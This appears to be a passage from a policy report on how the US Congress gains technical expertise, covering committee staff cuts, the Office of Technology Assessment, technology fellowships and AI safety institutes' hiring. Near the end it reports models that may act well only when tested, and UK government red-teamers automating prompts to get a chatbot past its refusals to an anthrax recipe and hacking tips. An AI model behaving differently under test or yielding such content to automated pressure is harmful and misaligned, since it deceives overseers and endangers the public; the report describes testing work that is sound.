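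The same testimony describes an AI working group with more than 300 members from 78 Senate offices, who meet online to compare experiences. A trainer interviewed in AEI's *Can Congress Use AI* teaches congressional staff what a language model is and how to prompt one, and shows them the approved models side by side. The trainer said many had fallen behind because they had no time to learn. One of the most common early uses was inventing acronyms for bill titles. The working group and the training make aides better users of AI, but they won't do much to help aides question the people who build it, because the participants mostly talk to each other.

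### Why committees have fewer experts

Congress used to employ many more of the people who write the briefings. *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026) traces professional committee staff to a 1946 law that allowed each standing committee to hire specialists in its subject regardless of their politics. Congress wanted to oversee an executive branch that had grown enormously during the New Deal and the Second World War. By 1992 House committees had 2,233 staff.

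In their 1994 campaign platform, the Contract with America, House Republicans promised to cut committee staff by a third. They won, and the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, made the cut in the rules that the House adopted on the first day of the new Congress. Committee staff fell from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 in 1995. The cut moved power from the committees to the Speaker's office, which may be one reason later Speakers of both parties did not reverse it. In 2023 House committees had 1,170 staff, 40 per cent fewer than in 1994.

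According to the Brennan Center, the House science committee lost nearly 45 per cent of its staff between 1994 and 2016. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, lost nearly 35 per cent between 1994 and 2015. The Congressional Research Service lost more than 27 per cent over the same period. It also stopped lending its experts to committees.

These figures measure the number of staff, not their knowledge, and a small staff of specialists could outperform a large staff of generalists. Chatbots may also make up for some of the lost staff by drafting and summarising. But with fewer aides, each has less time to call researchers, which is how they would become fluent in machine learning.

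The Brennan Center's example of what can go wrong is a "virtual fence" of sensors, radars and cameras that Boeing built along the US border. Congress spent nearly $1 billion on it between 2005 and 2011. Boeing promised "proven technology" in its 2007 testimony, but it had not tested the system adequately, and the system didn't work properly. Signs of trouble appeared as early as 2007, yet apparently nobody raised them in oversight. An aide could have asked where the system had been proven without knowing anything about radar, but would have needed time to find out that the question was worth asking.

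### What an investigation adds

Between 2019 and 2020, a House antitrust subcommittee spent 16 months investigating Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook. According to Lenhart, who worked in Congress as a technologist and aide from 2020 to 2023, the subcommittee received 1,287,997 documents from the four companies and third parties, took submissions from 60 antitrust experts, and interviewed more than 240 people, including former employees of the four and people from other companies in the same markets.

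An aide who read one document a minute for 40 hours a week would have needed more than ten years to finish all the documents. Committee staff can divide that work among themselves, which a personal aide covering six other subjects can't do. A House committee can also subpoena documents and witnesses, so a company that ignores its request risks a legal order. Someone with only technical knowledge can notice that an answer is incomplete but can't make the company hand over the missing file.

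Lenhart says the interviews took thousands of hours. Even divided among several people, that is comparable to the roughly 1,100 hours Collins probably spent with physicists before he could talk physics with them. Former employees were especially useful because they could describe how a company really worked and no longer had to defend it. An inquiry into AI testing would also have to look for former employees.

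In 2018, members' questions to Mark Zuckerberg showed how little they knew about social media. In July 2020, according to Lenhart, the subcommittee's questions were so specific that they caught the four chief executives off guard. Lenhart argues for more committee staff and chose a case that supports her argument. The comparison with 2018 is also loose, because different committees held those hearings and Zuckerberg spoke only for Facebook. But the subcommittee had been gathering documents and interviews since 2019, which probably explains why its questions were so specific.

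The preparation did not determine what Congress did next. Lenhart also praises committee staff for drafting a data privacy bill in 2022, but Congress had still not passed a privacy law by November 2023, when the Brennan Center published its report.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress also used to have specialists whom all its committees could share, in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to study new technologies and their likely effects. Committee heads requested its reports, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, had to approve them. Transformer puts the total at some 750 reports in 23 years. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) recalls that they covered subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. When Congress was revising the Clean Air Act, OTA staff modelled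 for two committees what different provisions would do.

Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes how, for each study, the office put experts and interested parties who disagreed in the same room, then published a report that set out options and made no recommendations. The staff who ran these panels heard specialists criticize each other's work, which is close to what Collins means by immersion, so they could tell a committee which objections the specialists took seriously.

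The office took most of a decade to earn trust. By 1977 its first director had resigned, the Republican vice chair of its board had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Board members also had their own aides working there. The board then gave up its say in hiring and choosing advisers. In 1984 the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and the office refused. By 1988 the Associated Press was describing the office as nonpartisan.

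In 1995, Gingrich's Republicans stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost $22 million a year, as part of their push for smaller government. Goldman, who wants to bring it back, thinks it closed for lack of demand, because too few members had used it. The two explanations are compatible. Only committee heads could request reports, and other members got summaries, so most members had little to lose when it closed, which made it easier to abolish.

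### The bill to revive it, and the case against

On 29 October 2026, four Democratic representatives and one Republican introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks. It could take on scientists and engineers for up to a year while they are on leave from universities, industry or research groups. It would also coordinate with the GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating work.

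Sean Casten, one of the sponsors, makes the most persuasive argument for the proposal in the Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). He is confident evaluating energy technologies but claims no such expertise in cybersecurity or in gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population, so even a member who knows one technical field well needs someone to ask about the others.

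The Belfer Center, which supports a new office, expects opponents to argue that more spending on Congress wastes taxpayers' money, that Congress is a body for generalists, that existing agencies already do long-term thinking about technology, and that plenty of outside experts are willing to help.

The third objection is serious. In 2019 the GAO set up a science and technology team to take over much of the OTA's work, and by August 2023 it had grown from 49 people to 157. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who has argued for reviving the OTA, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. If Congress wants quick technical answers, it might get them sooner by giving this team more money and a two-week deadline than by starting again. The objection about generalists is weaker, because generalists need specialists on call. Outside experts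 are plentiful, but the Brennan Center cites a study in which even strongly ideological aides trusted Congress's own support agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their views.

Funding is a bigger problem for the bill, which specifies no amount. The most recent request was for $6 million, the same amount House Democrats proposed in 2019 (Cahlink, 2019, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*). That is about an eighth of the OTA's old budget, adjusted for inflation, and equals what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in 2025. Zach Graves, who has written with Kosar in favour of revival, thinks an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million. Earlier revival bills failed to advance, and the sponsors introduced this one with about two months left in the current Congress.

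The two-week deadline addresses the lack of demand that Goldman blames for the OTA's closure, because an aide with a hearing next month can't wait a year for a report. But nobody becomes fluent in a subject in two weeks, so the office would need people who were already fluent in it. Scientists on a year's leave would bring recent practical knowledge of AI, which matters because the field changes so fast. Permanent staff would have to know the rest, such as how a committee works and which of last year's advisers turned out to be right.

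Germany's parliament never closed its equivalent of the OTA. According to Transformer, it was therefore among the first to publish a study of generative AI, six months after the release of ChatGPT. Kosar points out that civil servants do more to develop policy in parliamentary systems, whereas the US Congress has to write the laws itself. So Congress probably needs such an office more than the German parliament does. But an early study is only useful if members read it, and too few members of Congress ever turned to the OTA.

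## How do technical fellowships place specialists in government, and what do the fellows do there?

The bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment would let Congress borrow scientists and engineers for a year. Charities and scientific societies already lend Congress such specialists, usually one to an office. Travis Moore founded one of these programmes, the nonprofit TechCongress, because he had needed such help himself. In 2013 he worked for Representative Henry Waxman, who had to vote on a bill about sharing information on cyber threats. Moore wanted to know what counts as personally identifiable information and how companies anonymise data. He found nobody on the congressional staff who could tell him, so he asked a technology company's lobbyist. In *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*, Moore (2021) estimated that fewer than 20 of nearly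 3,500 legislative staff had a background in technology.

According to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), he modelled the idea on a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation programme that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) also manages placements for fellows sponsored by more than 30 scientific societies. The Horizon Fellowship places people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Nearly all the figures on what these programmes achieve come from the programmes themselves.

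### Who gets in

None of the three requires an applicant to have trained or tested an AI model. AAAS has the strictest formal rule. A 2019 Congressional Research Service memo, which Moore attached to his testimony, lists a doctorate as the entry requirement. The doctorate can be in engineering, mathematics, medicine, or a natural or social science, so psychologists and computer scientists are both eligible.

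TechCongress asks for at least two years of full-time work, or a recent master's or doctorate. A programming bootcamp counts as technical education. According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, every fellow has worked on creating or analysing technology, or on putting technology policy into practice. Such policy work need not involve any engineering. Khan recalls in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that the programme at first looked for people with degrees or experience in science and engineering. It later took journalists, geneticists, public health researchers and economists. For 2027 it also wants one or two people who know about energy, government services or how research works.

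Horizon has the most open entry requirements. It accepts "deep self-study" as evidence of expertise, alongside coursework, jobs, research and policy writing, according to its call for 2027 applicants in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*. Past fellows include historians and lawyers. Horizon also runs a part-time course for people moving into AI policy. It asks them for prior engagement with AI or public policy, according to the notice in La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026), so some may start without having practiced machine learning or read much about it.

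An office therefore can't infer much from the title "fellow" about what a person can judge. A fellow who tested models at a developer has contributory expertise in the work the office wants to question. A geneticist has referred expertise, and someone who has studied the subject alone may have only primary source knowledge. The programmes reasonably place people with such different backgrounds, since Congress also legislates on electricity grids and medical records. But an office that wants help with AI developers has to ask each candidate what work they have done.

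Places are competitive. Moore counted 865 applicants to his programmes in a single year, some of them willing to take a six-figure pay cut. For one class in 2023, 35 to 40 people out of several hundred reached a video interview, according to TechCongress' *The Selections Process for our June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. Under TechCongress' *Selection Timeline*, a technical panel first scores applications, without seeing names, on motives, qualifications and skill at explaining technology to lay people. Those who pass have a 20-minute interview and then a 45-minute one, and the staff check references. Horizon adds a short paid work test.

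These steps are good at finding people who can explain things, but interviewers who don't know the subject find it harder to tell whether the explanations are right, as the outsiders' marks in Collins's 2015 test showed. TechCongress also asks for a policy memo, and Khan accepts that chatbots can help people write one. A polished memo is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than it was before 2022.

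### Learning Congress, then finding an office

TechCongress begins with three weeks of orientation. The 2026 class learned how a bill becomes law, which committee controls what, and how to write a memo and plan a hearing. They toured the Congressional Research Service and heard about the job from former fellows, including Anna Lenhart, who worked on the House antitrust investigation as a TechCongress fellow in 2020. Fellows also visit universities, civil society groups and technology companies. Horizon's training is part-time and remote, runs from January to March, and ends with a weekend in Washington.

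Both courses teach technical people about government and cover very little technology. That makes sense for an engineer who comes straight from an AI developer, but a climate specialist who ends up with an AI portfolio has to learn the subject on the job. TechCongress gives each fellow up to $2,000 for courses and conferences, which a fellow in that position could reasonably spend on a machine-learning conference.

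Fellows then look for an office themselves. TechCongress arranges meetings and invites congressional staff to a reception, and in 2026 the interviews ran through February and March. TechCongress says no fellow has ever failed to find a place. Horizon claims a matching rate of nearly 100 per cent and says most of its fellows get several offers. Fellows don't always get the placement they wanted. Victoria Houed, who applied in 2019, told Roll Call that she had hoped to work on consumer protection but ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. Some committees whose work requires security clearances are reluctant to take fellows, who do not have to hold one.

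According to *What I Learned From One Year Interning at TechCongress*, the programme had 123 fellows over ten years and hoped to place 20 more in 2026. Sixteen people arrived that January, and TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 placements, ten in personal offices and five with committees. Nine of the 15 fellows cover artificial intelligence, but some do so only in connection with another subject, such as the electricity that data centres need or the future of work. Only two portfolios mention governing or regulating AI, those of Elizabeth Merrigan, with Senator Brian Schatz, and Katherine Jin, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Stephen Duraiswamy, in the office of Representative Matt Van Epps, has a range of subjects typical of a personal-office aide, covering science, space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education.

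An office can also assign a fellow to urgent work unrelated to technology. *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* describes how Cook, who had spent a decade in the army, pitched himself to Representative Darrell Issa as someone who could reform the patent office. His first day was 15 August 2021, when Kabul fell. A colleague who knew he had been a soldier told him to see what he could do about Afghanistan, and he spent his first months helping to get Americans out. He later did some technology policy work, and regards the evacuation as the most rewarding part of the year. The office's decision was understandable, but a programme that counts placements would still record his as placing a technologist in Congress.

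### Pay, term and what follows

The two programmes that recruit for technology publish these terms for 2027. TechCongress's come from a job notice by TechCongress (2026).

| Level | Usual experience | Term | Pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress fellow | Two to six years, or a recent graduate degree | January to October | $78,000 equivalent |
| TechCongress senior fellow | Eight years or more | January to December | $100,600 |
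| Horizon junior fellow | Under three years, no doctorate | Six months, think tanks only | $78,000 |
| Horizon fellow | Three years or more, or a doctorate | 12 months, possible second term | $130,000 |
| Horizon senior fellow | 12 years or more | 12 months, possible second term | $190,000 or more |

Someone with a new doctorate in machine learning would earn $52,000 a year more at Horizon than at TechCongress. Horizon has raised its middle-level salary by about 15 per cent in a year, from $113,000 for 2026. AAAS fellows serve for 12 months from September.

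A fellow's time in the office is shorter than the term. An early-career TechCongress fellow who settles into an office in mid-March has about seven and a half months there before the end of October. Moore came to think that even a full year was too short. He told the Siegel Family Endowment, a foundation that funds TechCongress, that a fellow who produces one unit of work in the first year can produce three in the second, nine in the third and 27 in the fourth. The foundation's report, *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), gives no measurements behind these numbers, and tripling every year seems implausible for long. Still, the general point that people do more as they gain experience agrees with what most people say about learning a job, and it led TechCongress to change its programme. TechCongress had planned to bring technologists in for a year and send them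 back to industry, but it now tries to get them permanent jobs in Congress.

TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* reports that 35 of 130 fellows, a little over a quarter, had become full-time congressional staff by the end of the 2025 class. Five of them came from that class, and four of the five stayed with the office or committee that had hosted them. Ilona Bodnar became a technical policy adviser to the Senate's homeland security committee. Dhruv Kathuria became a legislative assistant whose subjects include labour, trade, manufacturing and telecommunications as well as emerging technologies. Permanent jobs keep technologists in Congress but may also turn them into generalists.

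In 2023 Moore wanted Congress to have about 60 technologists on its staff by 2026, enough for one to be present whenever staff discussed a policy. He said it had just under 30 at the time. Even if all 35 former fellows still worked there, TechCongress would have supplied little more than half of the 60.

Horizon says that over 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government roles, including policy jobs outside government. TechCongress's figure of a quarter counts only jobs in Congress. TechCongress also says that about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third go to civil society groups or think tanks, and a third return to industry in jobs closer to policy. Counted Horizon's way, TechCongress's rate would be at least two-thirds, and nearly 100 per cent if the industry jobs count as policy roles. Neither programme says how many former fellows still work on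 the technology they came to advise on.

Congress has copied the model once with public money, through the Technology and National Security Fellowship, which it authorised in the defence act for 2020. The fellowship places people with science and engineering backgrounds in the Defense Department or congressional offices for a year. Fellows in Congress need three years of relevant work experience. Several state legislatures also have fellowships or are planning them. When people from 14 states met in Washington in October 2025, they said raising money was their biggest problem.

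Unlike fellowships that place specialists in government, the *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* at Georgetown's McCourt School teaches people who already work for Congress how to write laws that agencies can carry out.

### The 2018 evaluation

TechCongress's guidance for applicants says that a successful fellow is one who learns from the experience and works out what to do next, so output is not the main measure. To find out what fellows do for an office, one has to look at an evaluation from the programme's third year.

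Shorr (2018), in *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, interviewed ten fellows. Two were the entire first class, three came from the second, and five were then serving. Shorr waited until the third month to interview those five so that they would have something to report. He also interviewed seven senior aides who had supervised fellows, four of them Democrats and three Republicans.

He asked the fellows which tools they had used. Seven had written letters for a member to send to a company or agency, six had helped to run hearings, and five had joined meetings with visitors to the office. Three had worked on roundtables and three on internal memos or reports, but only two on bills. One fellow each had worked on resolutions, amendments, commissioning studies from bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, and finding information quickly for colleagues. Letters are easy to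 learn, and bills take a long time. One fellow thought letters worked by shaming the recipient, and another thought that an office that really cared about something should legislate.

The most common tools on this list are ways of questioning outsiders, which is encouraging if fellows are to question developers. Some suit a fluent questioner better than others. A company can have its lawyers draft the reply to a letter, and in a hearing the member speaks while the fellow sits behind. A meeting in the office is closest to Collins's argument with Barish, because the fellow can ask a question, hear the answer and ask another. Shorr found that fellows were especially valuable in these meetings and called them "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors". Both fellows and supervisors told him how useful it was to have someone who could check a visitor's claims. Some committee offices had an almost constant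 stream of visitors.

A supervisor with no technical background can see that a fellow has made a lobbyist uncomfortable, but can't easily tell whether the fellow was right, because a fellow who wrongly dismissed a sound claim would look just as sharp in the meeting.

Fellows learned the job quickly by being in the office. In the first month, one noticed that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. Another took over a colleague's work after two months, when the colleague left. One said that 95 per cent of the learning was showing up and watching how the office worked. A fellow who arrived knowing nothing about policy at first struggled to see why conversations counted as work, but later spent whole days in them, collecting views to turn into advice. Julie Lin, a hardware engineer from Microsoft who was a fellow in 2022, told TechCongress that most of what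 she needed to know passed by word of mouth and was never written down.

Fellows arrive with technical knowledge and spend the year immersed mainly in Congress, learning how lawmaking works. Congressional aides may also learn some of that technical knowledge from them. An aide who talked about technology with a fellow for 20 minutes a day over seven and a half months would get about 55 hours of contact, more than four times as much as in a six-week course. The aide would get one person's view of the field rather than exposure to a research community. This may still be the easiest way for a busy aide to get started, but none of the programmes reports whether aides learn this way.

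Two of Shorr's fellows doubted the value of technical expertise. One, who had more policy experience than most, credited their success to being "an activist more than a technologist". This fellow thought the important skill was breaking a problem into pieces that Congress could act on, and that engineers knew far more than an office could use. Shorr answered that too few people had both backgrounds to fill a programme. Questioning a company also differs from passing a bill, because an activist may know when to press and still miss that a test used the wrong version of the product.

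The other doubter worried about "overconfidence in a domain area I actually don't have expertise in". He had clashed with two other fellows, one current and one former, over an issue in his own field, and this made him more careful about subjects he did not know first-hand. His remark seems the most important in the evaluation, because offices treat a fellow as an expert on technology in general. In a meeting about an AI model, a cybersecurity engineer will be asked for a verdict they may not be able to give, and nobody else in the room will notice if it's wrong.

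Politics limits which questions fellows can pursue. Shorr's interviewees said that Democrats pressed companies harder, while Republicans were tougher on government agencies. One fellow said that members and aides avoided pressing either group harder than their own party usually did, and warned that anyone who went further should expect pushback. One supervisor kept fellows off politically charged topics. These accounts date from 2018 and concern technology in general, and AI may now divide the parties differently.

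Supervisors praised the fellows generously. One preferred TechCongress fellows to some of the health fellows, who tended to want to just watch. Another found AAAS fellows slower to move beyond their research specialty and less familiar with how government works. These are only two people's opinions, and the second supervisor might have met different kinds of AAAS fellows in another year.

Shorr wrote that his project did not probe for weakness as a typical evaluation would, and he put some operational advice in a separate confidential report. He worked with Moore on the questions. Everyone he interviewed had chosen to become a fellow or to host one. He did not test any fellow's judgement or compare their offices with others. His interviews are good evidence of how fellows spent their time and how much their hosts liked having them, but they give little reason to believe or doubt that the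 fellows judged companies' claims correctly.

### The Zuckerberg hearings

While Shorr was doing his interviews, Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress for about ten hours. Members wanted to know how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used Facebook to try to influence the 2016 election, but many of them questioned him badly. Interviewees cited the hearings as the clearest evidence that Congress lacked technical knowledge and the best advertisement for TechCongress.

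A fellow who had prepared one member for the hearings said it was hard to feel anything but disappointed. The fellow blamed a lack of technical staff in members' offices and described their own office as an outlier. That could well be true, but the fellow was judging their own work. Time limits are another possible explanation. A senator usually has five minutes, so a witness who gives a long, courteous answer can leave no time for a follow-up question, however well an aide has prepared it.

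Moore has since argued that hearings improved as more technologists joined the staff. He told the Siegel Family Endowment that exchanges were much more thoughtful when a Facebook whistleblower testified in 2021 and the head of OpenAI in 2023 than they had been in 2018. The comparison is unfair because a whistleblower, unlike a chief executive protecting a company, comes to help the committee. By 2023, members had had five more years to learn about technology, with or without fellows. Moore also noted that the Senate Judiciary Committee held four hearings on technology in the two years before Zuckerberg's, and had already held 11 in the Congress then sitting. These counts measure interest in the subject, which ChatGPT would have raised anyway.

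The July 2020 antitrust hearing is better evidence for Moore because Lenhart was on the subcommittee's staff. But she was one person on a large investigation, and a fellow without access to the investigation's documents might have made little difference.

### Has a fellow changed what an office asked an AI developer?

TechCongress' *our impact* lists helping to organise the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among the programme's achievements. The transcript in Hendrix (2023), *Transcript* shows that an IBM executive and the AI critic Gary Marcus also testified. The programme does not say whether its help involved choosing those witnesses, writing the questions or arranging the room.

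Some offices with ties to the programme do ask good questions. In his *letter to OpenAI*, Schatz asked how large a misuse problem would have to grow before the company's monitoring was highly likely to catch it. To answer, a developer has to give a threshold or admit that it doesn't have one. Schatz's office had hired a former fellow, Sunmin Kim, by 2018, and now hosts another fellow. But Schatz signed the letter, and it doesn't show who thought of the question. It could have been any of his aides or an outside researcher.

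The closest thing to a documented case of a fellow questioning an AI developer is in *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* by Nickelson, a roboticist who spent 2025 working for Senator Ben Ray Luján on the Commerce Committee. Her team spent two to five days preparing a briefing for each hearing, with questions the senator could ask and get answered within five minutes. She explained to colleagues why companies spend millions protecting the numbers that make up a neural network. She writes that she could ask lobbyists technical questions that showed their company was not really trying to solve the problem. Fellows should be able to do this, but she names neither the company nor the question, so readers can't check whether the company was an AI developer or whether she was right.

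The best-described results concern government agencies. Crystal Grant, who had a doctorate in genetics, worked remotely for Senator Elizabeth Warren from the summer of 2020. None of the three bills she worked on was introduced, but she also examined the statistical methods of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By her account, the agency then corrected its miscalculated figures for the risk of death from Covid among people of colour. She credits her doctorate, which trained her to spot problems in a study and suggest fixes. The case is encouraging for AI because developers' safety claims also rest on statistics, and a geneticist could find some of the same mistakes in them without having trained a model. However, the agency had to answer to the public for its figures and presumably published enough for an outsider to check them, whereas developers often publish less.

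### What a better study would compare

Offices choose whether to host a fellow, so those that do might have asked better questions even without one. In Shorr's sample, members' committee assignments explained seven of the ten placements, so these offices already had more reason than most to care about technology. A convincing study would compare host offices with similar offices that had no fellow. The fairest comparison would be with offices that interviewed a fellow and lost that person to another office, because they wanted a technologist just as much. There must be a good number of these, since most Horizon fellows get more than one offer.

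Researchers could then collect the letters and hearing questions that both groups addressed to AI developers before, during and after the fellowship. They could remove the names and ask machine-learning researchers to judge whether the answer to each question would tell the office something it didn't know, and whether the company could answer with only a general assurance. They could also check whether the office followed up on weak answers. Written questions alone won't be enough, because any office can now ask a chatbot to draft a technical-sounding letter. Follow-up questions in a live exchange would be a better sign of fluency.

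Shorr thought fellows were most useful in private meetings, which leave no transcript. A researcher could simulate these meetings by asking former employees of AI developers to play lobbyists and present aides with a mix of sound and misleading claims. The study would record which claims the aides challenged with and without a fellow in the room. Unlike interviews with satisfied supervisors, it would count both the misleading claims that fellows caught and the sound ones they wrongly challenged.

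Only nine of TechCongress's 2026 fellows have any AI in their portfolio, so a study would have to pool several years and include fellows from Horizon and AAAS. Researchers would also need to know which offices in the comparison group had a fellow from another programme. Moore told the House in 2021 that there was no comprehensive list of congressional fellows and asked it to start a public register, which would cost very little.

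The same data could show whether fellows who had trained or tested AI models did better than those from other fields. TechCongress has admitted enough of both to compare them. If the fellows with machine-learning experience did no better, the programmes would be right to ignore that experience when choosing people for AI portfolios. If they did much better, the programmes should start asking for it.

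## How do AI safety institutes and regulators recruit researchers, and do they keep them?

A technical fellow can ask a developer whether the model it tested had the same safeguards as the one it sells, but a government that employs people who can run tests can sometimes check the answer itself. In May 2026 a reporter watched four staff of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct requests, but after they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it gave them a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. OpenAI presumably did not know about this weakness, so its lobbyists could not have told an aide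 about it. The team tells companies about the weaknesses it finds so that they can fix them.

UK AISI is an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act and can penalise developers who break the rules. All three need people with contributory expertise and have to compete with developers for them.

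### What testers do that aides cannot

Like aides, testers read developers' documents, but they also know how such documents are produced. UK AISI's job advert *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed in June 2026, sought people to study whether tests of AI remain reliable as models change. Some models may recognise when they are being tested, and a model that behaved well only during tests would still pass them. The work can include reviewing companies' *safety cases*, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough to release. Applicants for the scientist posts need hands-on research experience with language models and an ability to "poke holes in safety claims".

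An aide can also find flaws in an argument, as Collins did with Barish, but a tester can then rerun a doubtful experiment. UK AISI can also compare companies, because several let it see their models' reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before it answers. An aide who hears from one company at a time can't easily tell whether its results are unusual.

Even good recruits depend on developers for access to models and information about them. Developers do not tell UK AISI's researchers how they train their best models, and they can refuse to hand a model over. In April 2026 Anthropic let the institute test Mythos, which the company held back from the public because it was good at finding security flaws. No other government body outside the United States got access, and the institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Later in the year the Financial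 Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

The British government has shown little interest in forcing developers to cooperate. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records a written question about whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, described the institute's work as research and said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

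### How UK AISI recruits

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has roughly 100 staff, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Ordinary civil-service pay would attract few machine-learning researchers, so the institute adds a technical allowance. Its *Misuse Red Team* job advert, which closed in September 2026, lists five levels of pay. At the lowest level, a researcher earns £65,000 to £75,000, of which £39,850 is civil-service base pay. At the highest, the total is £145,000, made up of £74,605 in base pay and a £70,395 allowance.

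The UK government contributes 28.97 per cent of a researcher's base pay to their pension but nothing on the allowance that makes up the rest of their salary. At the top level it contributes about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the same rate applied to the whole salary.

The allowance also falls when base pay rises. In the June advert, base pay at the top level was £71,525. By September it had risen by £3,080, but the allowance had fallen by the same amount, so the total stayed at £145,000. If companies keep raising salaries and this ceiling does not change, the institute will become less competitive each year.

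UK AISI's selection process looks more like a company's than a fellowship's. TechCongress and Horizon accept people who have never trained or tested a model. For its red team, UK AISI looks for hands-on research with language models and publications at leading machine-learning conferences, among other things. Candidates for its technical jobs take coding tests or technical interviews. Because the institute already employs practitioners, someone on staff can judge whether a candidate's answers are correct as well as clear.

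The AI Security Institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Policy and operations staff have to meet the usual civil-service rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship or EU settled status. Xander Davies, one of the red team's two leaders, is a 25-year-old American who went to Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

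Security vetting limits this openness. The two more common kinds, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, which gives access to the most sensitive material, usually requires at least ten. Many jobs need none of these, but the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for the Counter Terrorism Check. A researcher who moves from California for two years might become eligible only shortly before leaving. Until then they could test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but they might not be able to see intelligence about real attackers.

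### Do the researchers stay?

Some staff at UK AISI describe their time there as a government "tour of duty", and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the institute, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and as of May 2026 it could soon be worth $900 billion. People who accept such terms presumably care about the work, but a tour of duty is temporary, and their old employers can offer them much more money at any time.

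The AI Security Institute has made public only the departures of its leaders. Its careers page describes Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director, and the institute has since invited expressions of interest in the research director job. Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May 2026, and Henry de Zoete had become director by September.

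Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remains vice-chair and has a part-time post at Stanford University.

Several of these people kept a connection with the institute, which reduces the loss. In June, Irving was still advising the team that studies whether tests remain reliable. An adviser can still pass on tacit knowledge, such as which of last year's tests gave misleading results.

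The leadership changes don't show how long ordinary researchers stay. Judging that would require data on the typical time in post at each pay level and on where people go next. Some turnover may help, because a researcher who left a developer last spring knows more about current practice than one who left four years ago. The most damaging losses would be the people who built the institute's tests and know how they go wrong. Staff who expect to return to a developer might also go easy on it, a bias that higher pay would only partly address.

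### CAISSI's budget and directors

CAISI has much less money than UK AISI. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which implies that UK AISI gets about $80 million a year. The £360 million (about $480 million) that The New York Times gives for UK AISI must therefore cover several years, so comparing it directly with CAISI's $10 million would exaggerate the gap.

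At $200,000 each, $10 million would pay 50 testers and leave nothing for computing or anybody else's salary. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, and another to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, but withdrew both. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. That is probably true, but $20 million would fund a small team, while $100 million would fund something like UK AISI.

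The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and dismissed them within days. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after about three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a Commerce Department official said the appointment was interim from the start. Arvind Raman, who runs the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting director. Officials expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but the center still lacked one in November.

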